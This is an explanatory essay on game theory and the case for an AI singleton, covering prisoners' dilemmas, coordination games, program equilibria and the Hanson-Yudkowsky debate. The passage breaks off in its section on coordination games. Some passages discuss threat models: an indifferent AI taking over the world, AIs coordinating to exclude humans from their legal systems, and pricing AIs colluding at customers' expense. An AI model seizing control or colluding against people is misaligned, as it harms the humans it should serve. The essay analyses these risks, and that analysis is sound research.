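# Would one AI resolve prisoners' dilemmas, coordination games and ultimatum games better than many?

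## The three games and what a singleton is

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), that agency is usually one dominant AI. A common argument for a singleton comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Agents can each choose sensibly by their own goals and still end up with an outcome they all like less than another they could have had. The textbook example is an arms race, in which both countries pay for weapons, neither gains an edge, and both would rather have kept the money. A single AI with authority over both sides could choose the better outcome directly, while several AIs with separate goals might never reach it if none could overrule the others.

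The strength of this argument depends on the game, because a solution to the problem in one game may not solve the problem in another. In a prisoners' dilemma, the problem is cheating. In a coordination game, the players have to match each other's choices, and in an ultimatum game, they have to divide a sum without losing it.

### The games

The textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium* describes a strategic game as a model of interacting decision-makers, called players. Each player has a set of possible actions and cares about the others' actions as well as its own. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. It need not be money, and it already includes any concern the player has for others' welfare.

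The prisoners' dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row. The story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted to make the idea accessible to psychologists. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets a reward, R = 3. If both defect, each gets a punishment, P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a higher payoff (5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, 1 rather than 0 against a defector). So two players who each follow their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

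In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) divides the incentive to defect into greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, which is 2 here. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector, which is 1 here. Clifton counts a symmetric two-player game as a social dilemma if R is larger than both P and S, 2R is larger than T + S, and greed or fear is above zero. The condition on 2R, which matters later, means that players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. With the payoffs above, taking turns would give each player an average of 2.5 per round, while steady cooperation would give 3.

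Coordination games come in several forms. In the pure form, two players each pick left or right, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Drivers settling on a side of the road play this kind of game, because they need to pick the same side but don't care which.

The stag hunt adds risk. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can go after a hare alone. With Clifton's numbers, a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter, and hunting the stag alone yields 0. A hare is worth 2 to a lone hare hunter but 1 if both chase hares, because they compete. The philosopher Brian Skyrms allows this variation in his book *The Stag Hunt*, where he describes the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit. Greed is negative here (2 − 3 = −1), while fear is still 1. Nobody gains by chasing a hare when the other hunts the stag, so the only reason to do it is doubt about the other hunter.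 On these payoffs, hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff when the chance that the other hunter will do the same is above one half.

Some coordination games also involve conflict, such as Bach or Stravinsky. In ProofWiki's *Solution to Bach or Stravinsky?*, Alexis and Beverley want to go to a concert together, but Alexis prefers Bach and Beverley prefers Stravinsky. If they go to the same concert, the one who prefers it receives 2 and the other receives 1. If they go to different concerts, both receive 0.

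The table gives the payoffs of these four games, with the first player's number first in each pair.

| Game (first action / second action) | Both take the first | Player 1 first, player 2 second | Player 1 second, player 2 first | Both take the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Pure coordination (left / right) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
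| Stag hunt (stag / hare) | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Bach or Stravinsky (Bach / Stravinsky) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The ultimatum game does not fit in such a table because its players move in turn. The proposer names a split of 100, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder accepts, each player gets the share named. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the simplest version, each player's payoff is the amount it receives.

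### Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can reach an outcome it prefers by changing only its own choice (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023, *Models in Microeconomic Theory*). An equilibrium is stable, but it can be worse for every player than another outcome. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoners' dilemma. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The stag hunt has two equilibria in which the players do not randomise, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt the hare, and both players prefer the first.

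The ultimatum game has many equilibria. A responder's strategy is a rule about which offers to accept. Suppose the responder refuses anything under 40. The proposer then does best to offer exactly 40, and at that offer the responder loses nothing by keeping the rule, so neither gains by changing strategy alone. The same reasoning works for any other threshold. There is even an equilibrium with no deal, in which the responder refuses every offer and the proposer offers nothing. The definition of equilibrium doesn't require that the responder would actually turn down 39 if offered it. A responder who cares only about its own share would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this can offer just 1.

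Pareto optimality is a weak test of an outcome's quality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative is better for one player and worse for none. In the prisoners' dilemma, mutual defection fails the test because mutual cooperation is better for both players. The other three outcomes pass, including the two in which one player exploits the other. In those two, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5, and any alternative that gives the cooperator more gives the defector less. In the ultimatum game, every accepted split of the 100 passes, whether it is 50–50 or 100–0, and only refusal fails.

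In Bach or Stravinsky, an equilibrium can fail to be Pareto-optimal even though nobody is tempted to cheat. A comment under the forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* describes a game of this kind, in which Alice and Bob want to meet but like different pubs. The commenter says that all its equilibria are Pareto-optimal, but that the players may not reach one because they prefer different ones. The first claim is true only if the players do not randomise. Bach or Stravinsky also has an equilibrium in which each player goes to their favourite concert with probability 2/3. They then miss each other with probability 5/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that the less lucky partner gets when they meet.

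If many AIs have bargained their way to a Pareto-optimal outcome, a singleton cannot do better for every player, because any alternative that is better for one player is, by definition, worse for another. Claiming that the singleton's outcome would still be better overall therefore requires a further standard, such as total welfare or fairness, and the claim is only as strong as the case for that standard.

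Total welfare favours mutual cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma, where the payoffs add up to 6, against 5 for exploitation and 2 for mutual defection. It doesn't decide between the two concerts, which each add up to 3, or between accepted splits in the ultimatum game, which all add up to 100. A standard of fairness can help there. It might favour an even split in the ultimatum game, or a coin toss between the concerts that gives Alexis and Beverley an expected 1.5 each. The standards can also conflict. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 7 and the other payoffs stay the same, exploitation adds up to 7 and cooperation still to 6, so a singleton that maximised the total would have one player exploit the other every time. Clifton's condition on 2R excludes such cases from the social dilemmas, but they can still occur. Adding payoffs also requires a common scale for comparing the players,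 which neither Nash equilibrium nor Pareto optimality needs.

Moving from an equilibrium to a Pareto-optimal outcome can also leave someone worse off. In the prisoners' dilemma, two players who both defect get 1 each. If a singleton replaces that with (5, 0), the outcome is Pareto-optimal, but the second player gets less than before. Only mutual cooperation improves on the equilibrium for both players. Similarly, in the ultimatum game, a singleton that imposes a 50–50 split on parties who would have settled at 60–40 leaves the proposer with 10 less. Imposing the even split may well be right, but the proposer would have no reason to want the singleton involved.

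### Bostrom's concept

The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word singleton from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that the agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, and Bostrom says all of them share "the ability to solve global coordination problems".

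Bostrom argues for having a singleton, provided it is a good one, because some of these problems may have no solution in a world with many independent agencies at the top. One is arms races, which are costly even without a war. Another, which he takes from a model by the economist Robin Hanson, is a race to colonise space that would burn up resources everyone could have used. He also lists extreme inequality, which could follow if one state or group gained a decisive technological lead, and evolutionary pressures that push a population towards a future nobody wants. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to nation states and beyond. He also lists disadvantages, above all that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation.

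The arms race fits the games above most closely, since theorists often model it as a prisoners' dilemma. Clifton agrees that a single dominant actor looks preferable at first sight for avoiding failures of cooperation. But he adds that the risk of conflict is lower only once the actor has achieved dominance, and that research in international relations on different distributions of power suggests the full analysis will be less simple.

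Bostrom's general claim is close to true by definition. An agency with effective control over both players in a prisoners' dilemma can bring about mutual cooperation, but it can equally bring about (5, 0) or (1, 1). The argument for a singleton therefore also has to establish which outcome the agency will choose.

In a mailing-list message headed *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom (1998) connected the concept of a singleton with global efficiency, then asked "efficient for what?" He answered that the singleton hypothesis does not specify this. A singleton could adopt any of a large number of global goals. One of his examples is letting humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

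A singleton does not have to be one mind or run everything. Bostrom writes that it could contain a great variety of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does. He would also count all advanced cultures together as a singleton if they came to hold the same basic values. The same goes for a world in which everyone followed a single self-enforcing moral code, provided the code was prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour at the level of world society.

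The breadth of Bostrom's definition complicates any comparison between one AI and many. A group of AIs that agreed on a code, monitored one another and made compliance worth each member's while could count as a singleton, and its success would then count as a singleton's success. In 2008, a commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK* objected that the world already has a singleton under so broad a definition. That overstates the point, since present moral codes do not stop arms races. But the comparison does need a narrower sense of "singleton", meaning one AI in the top position. Several AIs that cannot overrule each other would then count as many, whatever agreements they make.

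### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote that post during a long public argument with Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

Yudkowsky considered the future without a singleton the "obviously abhorrent" one. He argued that if many entities can each physically attack any other, they will spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence, and without a central system of property rights they will race to seize whatever is left. He thought a satisfactory future needed either a singleton or at least certain stable properties that hold everywhere. This did not require a single mind, since a constitutional system under majority control could supply those properties. He also insisted that we can't infer what an agent will do from the fact that it could become a singleton. An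 AI indifferent to people would take over if that gave it 1,000 units of value and trade gave it 10, but a benevolent AI might use the same option without harming or ruling anyone.

Hanson granted that people might want a singleton if they could choose its kind, and he did not claim that it would coordinate badly. He worried about how it would come about. If a group announces that its AI will take over the world, others may reasonably treat the announcement as an act of war, even if the AI is meant to have kind values, and expecting such a war can be enough to start one. He also doubted that separate agents are as bad at cooperating as the argument for a singleton requires. He wrote that economists understand quite well how even thoroughly selfish creatures can cooperate. Such creatures might have to spend somewhat more on policing than humans do, but a global economy could survive.

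On that last point the two disagreed less than it seems. Yudkowsky replied that his remarks about selfishness concerned beings with limited human attention, who cannot watch all their investments at once or inspect the source code of their advisers. AIs could do both. He expected many AIs to have "no trouble coordinating", and feared that they would use this to cut humans out of their legal systems. Neither man offered a model or data on how well AIs would coordinate, so the exchange shows little more than where they disagreed. If Yudkowsky was right about AIs, they could escape many prisoners' dilemmas among themselves without a singleton, and his case for one would have to rest more on what happens to everyone else.

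### Sole owner, planner, enforcer

Both men shifted between quite different accounts of what the agency at the top would do, and so does Bostrom. The claim that one AI would resolve the games better depends on different assumptions in each account.

A sole owner controls both positions in the prisoners' dilemma, much as one company might own two shops that used to compete, so nobody is left to defect. It ranks the four outcomes by its own goal, which is now the only one that counts. The payoffs of 3 and 3 measured what two separate players wanted, and the owner has no reason to use those payoffs. It may prefer the outcome in which both get 1, or a world without either player. The definition in *Singleton*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, explicitly allows for a singleton that obliterates civilisation on coming to power. Sole ownership is a better resolution of the game only if the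 former players' goals no longer matter or the owner's goal includes them.

A planner chooses for parties who keep their own goals. A world government that sets policy for its citizens would be a planner, and so would the AI that Yudkowsky hoped for in 2008, with values drawn from what humanity would endorse on reflection. The planner needs to know what the parties want, including private information they may have reason to misreport, and it needs a standard for choosing among Pareto-optimal outcomes when their wishes conflict. It also has to want to apply that standard, and its power does not guarantee that it will.

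An enforcer leaves the choice to the parties and makes their agreements binding. The closest example in Bostrom's paper is a superintelligence that acts as a "subtle enforcer" of background conditions such as security and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. An enforcer doesn't need to know anyone's payoffs, but it has to see whether the parties keep their word and be strong enough to hold them to it. The parties have to reach an agreement first, and each will sign only if it expects to do at least as well as it would by staying out. Agreement is easy in the prisoners' dilemma, because both players prefer getting 3 to getting 1. In the coordination game, Alexis and Beverley would still have to settle on a concert, and in the ultimatum game an enforcer could guarantee a 99–1 split as easily as a 50–50 one.

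## Prisoners' dilemmas: choosing jointly or making promises binding

A planner that maximises the sum of the payoffs picks mutual cooperation in the prisoners' dilemma. When two separate players both defect, each gets 1, so cooperation raises each player's payoff to 3 and the total from 2 to 6. A sole owner would choose the same outcome if its goal were to maximise that sum.

### What a joint choice adds

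When one AI controls both players' actions, neither player can exploit the other. This is an advantage even over separate AIs with almost the same goal, because they can still face a prisoners' dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that each supply one part of a service, at a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent values that overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equal. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and this continues down to 0. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and get 2 each. A single AI that ran both parts and valued the same things would choose 7 for both.

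The sum of the payoffs is a less reliable guide when the temptation payoff, T, is larger. If T is 7 instead of 5, a planner that maximises the sum gives one player 7 and the other 0. The second player would have got 1 if both had defected, so it would refuse to take part if it could. The thesis *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) rules out such cases by requiring R > (T + S)/2, which is equivalent to Clifton's condition 2R > T + S. With R = 3 and S = 0, T must be below 6.

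Even when the condition fails, the planner can give both players a higher expected payoff than mutual cooperation would. It could toss a fair coin to decide who gets the 7, so that each player expects 3.5 instead of 3. If the payoffs were money, the player with 7 could instead pay half of it to the other. The payoffs total 7 in all these arrangements, so the planner can't choose between them by comparing totals. It also needs a participation constraint, the requirement that each party expects to do at least as well as by staying out. Separate players could also agree to the coin toss, as long as something made the loser accept the result.

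### Repeated play

The best-known way for separate players to cooperate is to play the game repeatedly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a strategy called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. It works only if the players care enough about the future. The discount factor, γ, measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if the players are impatient or the game may end soon.

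Against a grim-trigger player, cooperating forever is worth R + γR + γ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − γ). Defecting now yields T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the usual payoffs, this threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so a player has no reason to defect if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Raising T to 7 raises the threshold to 4/6, or about 0.67.

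No outside party has to enforce this. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, so each player has a reason to carry out the threat once the other has defected. But the players must be able to see each other's past moves and must expect to meet again. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. Repetition also fails if a defection destroys the victim, because nobody is left to punish the defector. If the defector then does at least as well alone as it did under cooperation, no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation.

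The threat of retaliation is also weaker when news of a defection travels slowly. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, which Conitzer and Oesterheld summarise, the news spreads through a social network. As the researchers gradually changed the parameters, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from all the players to none. Mistakes are another problem, because a player using grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, even an accidental one. Baumann reports research in which more generous versions of tit for tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, did better because they stopped a single defection from setting off a chain of retaliation.

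Repeated play also has many other equilibria. According to the folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

### Contracts, mediators and gradual commitment

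If the players meet only once, a shared plan is not enough to secure cooperation. Even if a trusted random device tells both players to cooperate, each gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting while the other cooperates. In a correlated equilibrium, each player follows such a signal because no one gains by ignoring it. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium in a single prisoners' dilemma.

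A contract with a penalty does work. Suppose both players agree to cooperate, and an enforcer fines any player that defects. The fine must exceed greed (2), so that defecting against a cooperator yields less than the 3 from cooperating. It then also exceeds fear (1), so cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a legal contract as a conditional commitment, in which each party is bound only if the other is. Without that condition, the other player could exploit whichever player committed first.

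Baumann tested a related arrangement on learning agents playing simple social dilemmas. The players at first cooperated with probability 0.25 and, without intervention, learned to defect. He then added a planning agent that observed their actions and gave them extra rewards and penalties, which it chose by anticipating how the players would learn from them. The players learned to cooperate in all the games. When Baumann switched the planning agent off after 4,000 rounds, cooperation lasted in some games and broke down in others. In theory, this may be because mutual cooperation in a stag hunt is an equilibrium, so it can last once players reach it, while in a prisoners' dilemma it lasts only while something offsets the gain from defecting. Even in the games that needed continued intervention, the necessary rewards shrank over time.

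A mediator can produce cooperation without fines. It is a trusted program that chooses moves for any player who delegates to it. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects on that player's behalf. The table shows a player's payoff for each combination of its own choice and the other player's.

| Own choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
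|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate directly | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect directly | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than cooperating or defecting directly, and it is better than either when the other player delegates. Both players defecting directly is still an equilibrium, because a player who switched to delegating would still get 1. The mediator acts as a planner, but it chooses only one move, and only for players who give it that authority. Those players have to trust it to follow its published rule.

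Players can also bind themselves gradually, without a third party. In the slides for the talk *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer gives an example with a temptation payoff of 3, a reward of 2, a punishment of 1 and a sucker's payoff of 0. Two players, Red and Blue, take turns adding lines of code that they cannot take back. Each line makes the program cooperate with probability 0.4 and otherwise go on to the next line. If Red adds the first line and Blue refuses to add one, Red defects with probability 0.6. Blue can then get at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, whereas if both keep adding lines, they approach mutual cooperation and a payoff of 2 each.

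Conitzer and Oesterheld call this disarmament, by analogy with two countries that scrap warheads in turn. Each side must be able to verify the other's last step before taking its own, and neither should gain by stopping halfway. If players can only rule out whole actions, a safe sequence may not exist, and finding out whether one does is computationally hard in general. If they can also rule out particular ways of randomising, as in the example with the lines of code, they can always reach cooperation.

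### Programs that read each other's code

When players act through programs, they can write a conditional promise into the code. Each player submits a program that reads the other's source code and chooses an action. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, in which neither player gains by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1.

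In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot and object that it is brittle because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two programs with the same purpose defect against each other if their programmers used different languages. Critch points out that an extra comment in the code has the same effect.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but two programs that each start by running the other never finish. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, a program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, in which statements about programs can be written as statements about numbers.

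When FairBot plays against itself, each copy seems to be waiting for the other to move first. Critch reports that he put this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first. The two copies cooperate, for the following reason:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other program cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
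3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that whenever Peano Arithmetic proves "if P has a proof, P is true", it also proves P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists. Both copies find it, and both cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the result in the same way, as part of an argument that two FairBots are in equilibrium. Nobody can exploit FairBot if Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, because then it cannot prove that a defector will cooperate. A player who replaced its FairBot with a program that defects would get 1 instead of 3.

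Because FairBot tests what the other program does, two versions of it can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or formal systems. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. So Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against programs that cooperate with everyone. An AI that always cooperated would score 0 against PrudentBot, so even in a population of cooperative programs, an AI may need to make its cooperation conditional.

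The original proofs assume no limit on how long a program can search. Critch proved a version for programs that check only proofs up to a set length. If the limit is high enough, two FairBots cooperate, and so does any pair of programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will. Two FairBots defect if the limit is too low for them to find a proof. Real computers could therefore run such programs in principle, though Barasz and colleagues concede that agents of this kind are often far from efficient.

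In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a way to make simulation work. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 1%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every level has a 1% chance of cooperating without a further simulation, so the chain ends after 100 levels on average. The levels above then copy that cooperation. An unconditional defector gets only 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 on average against this program. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs that work by simulation treat two opponents alike if they act alike, so they don't have CliqueBot's weakness.

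All of these arrangements require each player to see the other's code and to be sure that the code they see is the code that will run. Even then, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because it is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the theory shows which programs a designer could sensibly submit, but not how an AI should reason or learn its way to cooperation by itself.

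### Similar agents

Two very similar agents might cooperate without inspecting each other or signing anything. If an AI plays against a copy of itself, the copy will probably make the same choice, so the AI can expect a payoff of about 3 from cooperating and about 1 from defecting. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts Hofstadter's example of a letter to 20 people. Each recipient can cooperate, which gives every other participant $2, or defect, which gives the recipient $5. Each gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects, while a lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The recipients learn from the letter that the organisers chose them because they think alike about such problems. Oesterheld argues that they should cooperate,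 because each person's cooperation makes it more likely that the others cooperate.

The standard objection is that one player's decision does not cause the others', so defecting earns $5 more whatever the other 19 people have decided. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects, and so recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory also considers what the action reveals about the other players' decisions, and so recommends cooperating if the players are similar enough. Philosophers have argued over the two theories for more than fifty years without settling the dispute.

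Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs in the prisoners' dilemma, an evidential reasoner expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%, so the players must be quite similar but need not be exact copies.

This argument has more practical use for software than for people. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that developers routinely copy software, so different people may each send a copy of the same AI to act for them. These copies would still count as many AIs, because each serves a different person. Whether they would cooperate depends on how training has shaped their decisions. In the research Conitzer and Oesterheld review, some learning methods produced behaviour closer to causal decision theory and others closer to evidential decision theory.

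### Side payments

Players who can transfer money might try paying each other to cooperate. Suppose each makes a binding offer to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. Cooperating is then best whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, it yields 3, because the payments cancel, while defecting yields 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 2.5 and defecting yields 1.

But players also choose what to offer, and the most profitable offer may not be one that leads to mutual cooperation. Suppose only player 1 makes an offer, to pay 1.5 if player 2 cooperates while player 1 defects. Player 1 then defects, and player 2 cooperates because that gets it 1.5 instead of 1. Player 1 keeps 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, more than it would get from mutual cooperation, but the total falls from 6 to 5. This works even if player 2 has offered to pay 2.5 for player 1's cooperation. Player 1 just has to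 add a promise to pay 3 if both cooperate, which commits it to defecting by making cooperation a bad choice for it.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, analysed such offers in general and found that binding side payments do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when the players have complete information and contracts cost nothing. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, letting two players take turns making offers preserves more of a certain type of efficiency than having them make offers simultaneously.

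The ability to make binding promises is therefore not enough, because a player can also bind itself to a scheme that leaves the other worse off than cooperation would. An enforcer could prevent this by upholding only terms that both players have signed. Player 2 would have no reason to sign a contract worth 1.5 when one worth 3 was available.

### When one planner does worse than several

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) states that in a traffic problem, decentralised competition is essential for achieving the greatest total welfare. This seems to reverse the argument for a single planner, but the result, which comes from *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025), depends heavily on what the planner is allowed to do.

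Traffic can take either of two roads. The top road always takes 1 unit of time, and the bottom road takes a time equal to the share of traffic using it, so 0.5 if half the cars are on it. The best split is half and half, for an average time of 0.75. But any car on the top road could save time by switching, and if they all switch, every trip takes 1. The problem resembles a prisoners' dilemma with many players.

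A single planner could send half the cars along the top road each day and rotate them, so that each car averages 0.75. But cars in the model may ignore their instructions, and a car that always takes the bottom road averages 0.5. To deter this, the planner would have to threaten to put more than three quarters of the traffic on the bottom road for a while, which would slow its own cars overall. Geffner and colleagues exclude such collective punishments, in which a planner chooses a flow that is worse for every planner than another it could have chosen, so a single planner cannot make the only threat that would work.

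Several planners can make the threat because competition between them causes congestion anyway. If n equal planners each minimise the travel time of their own cars on a single day, together they send n/(n + 1) of the traffic along the bottom road. Four planners would send 80%, more than the 75% needed. The planners can split the traffic evenly while the cars obey, and return to competing for a fixed period after a defection. Under the paper's rule, that period would be 12 days for four equal planners. In this network, the arrangement works whenever every planner controls less than a quarter of the traffic. It fails if there are one or two planners, or if one planner controls more than half the traffic.

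On any single day, competition makes traffic worse. The average time is 0.75 with one planner whose cars obey, about 0.78 with two equal planners and 0.84 with four. Competition helps only as a threat, much as mutual defection does under grim trigger. A single planner that could force cars to follow their routes, or fine those that didn't, would reach 0.75 on the first day. The result is therefore evidence against a singleton only if it can't make its instructions binding.

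Tomašev and colleagues also leave out the ban on collective punishments, which the impossibility proof relies on when a planner controls most but not all of the traffic. Geffner and colleagues proved the result only for this two-road network and conjecture a version for other networks. Competition can also do harm under different rules. In *Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (2021), vehicles choose which routing system to use, and the equilibrium they reach has the highest total cost.

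### What still needs one decision-maker

With the payoffs used here, separate AIs can each get 3 instead of 1 without a single decision-maker if they can check one another's actions or code and if a defector loses more than it gains. In the version with the larger temptation payoff, they can also reach the higher total of 7 by agreeing to an enforceable coin toss over who gets 7 and who gets 0. A planner that can override a refusal is needed only to impose that split without a coin toss or compensation, and the player who gets 0 would be unlikely to consider that a better resolution.

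The case for a single decision-maker is stronger where checking or punishment fails, for example when players meet only once, hide their code and have no mediator they trust. The hardest case is a surprise attack that leaves the victim unable to respond, which was part of Yudkowsky's worry in 2008. A later penalty may be useless against an attacker that has already won, so an enforcer would have to detect the attack and stop it in time, which takes far more power than fining a party that breaks a contract. A single owner of both sides would have no reason to launch the attack.

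A sole owner also doesn't have to monitor other players, search for proofs or sit through punishments after mistakes. Hanson expected a society of selfish agents to have enough resources to police itself. We can't tell from the game whether he was right, because its payoffs leave out the time and resources that monitoring, proof searches and punishments take.

The payoffs also leave out everyone except the players. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people sometimes want AI systems not to cooperate, for example when competing firms use them to set prices. If two firms' pricing programs cooperated, the firms would gain at their customers' expense. A single AI that owned both firms could charge the same high prices without an agreement, so replacing the two programs with one would not protect the customers.

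When enforcement is enough to resolve a prisoners' dilemma, it doesn't have to come from a single agency. A mediator between two AIs doesn't need authority over a third, and AIs that play the game repeatedly can cooperate without an enforcer.

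## Coordination games: agreeing on one of several good outcomes

In a coordination game, players need no extra incentive to keep an agreement. If Alexis and Beverley both go to the Bach concert, Alexis gets 2 and Beverley gets 1, and either would drop to 0 by leaving for the Stravinsky concert. Meeting at the Stravinsky concert is just as stable, with the payoffs reversed. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal equilibria, so the only difficulty is choosing the same one.

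Without communication, Alexis and Beverley may well fail to meet. In the equilibrium where both randomise, they meet only four times in nine. Beverley goes to Bach one time in three, so Alexis has an expected payoff of 2/3 from either concert and gains nothing by changing. The same is true for Beverley. A planner that sent them to the same concert, whichever it was, would leave both better off.

### A coin instead of a planner

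A coin toss can do the same. Alexis and Beverley agree that heads means Bach and tails means Stravinsky, and both watch the toss. If it lands heads, Alexis expects Beverley to go to Bach and would get 0 by going to Stravinsky. Beverley reasons the same way, even though she would have preferred tails. They always meet, and each gets 1.5 on average.

Aumann (1974), a game theorist, introduced the general idea in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, and Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used this game with a fair coin as an example. A random device picks a combination of actions with known probabilities and sends each player only its own part. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if obeying is always a best choice for a player who expects the others to obey. For player 1 in a two-player game, this means that for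 every action a that the device might recommend, and every alternative b,

Σ p(a, k) × [u(a, k) − u(b, k)] ≥ 0.

Here k runs over player 2's actions, p is the probability that the device picks that pair, and u is player 1's payoff. The same condition applies to player 2.

The coin can't force the players to do anything, and its result doesn't depend on what they want. They don't need an outsider to toss it. Each can announce 0 or 1 at the same moment, and they go to Bach if the numbers match and Stravinsky if they differ. As long as one player picks at random, the other can't bias the result.

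In laboratory coordination games, people follow signals that recommend what to play, whereas in a prisoners' dilemma they would gain by ignoring a signal to cooperate. The review *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Forges and Ray, 2024) describes two experiments in which subjects avoided mismatches in games like Bach or Stravinsky by following a random recommendation. In a further experiment, subjects followed recommendations less often as the payoffs became more unequal, or as they stood to lose less by ignoring them.

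### When signals fall short of control

Private signals can give players a higher average payoff than a public coin. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Aumann's version, each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Without randomising, the only equilibria are the two in which exactly one driver swerves, so a public coin that chooses between them gives each driver 4.5 on average.

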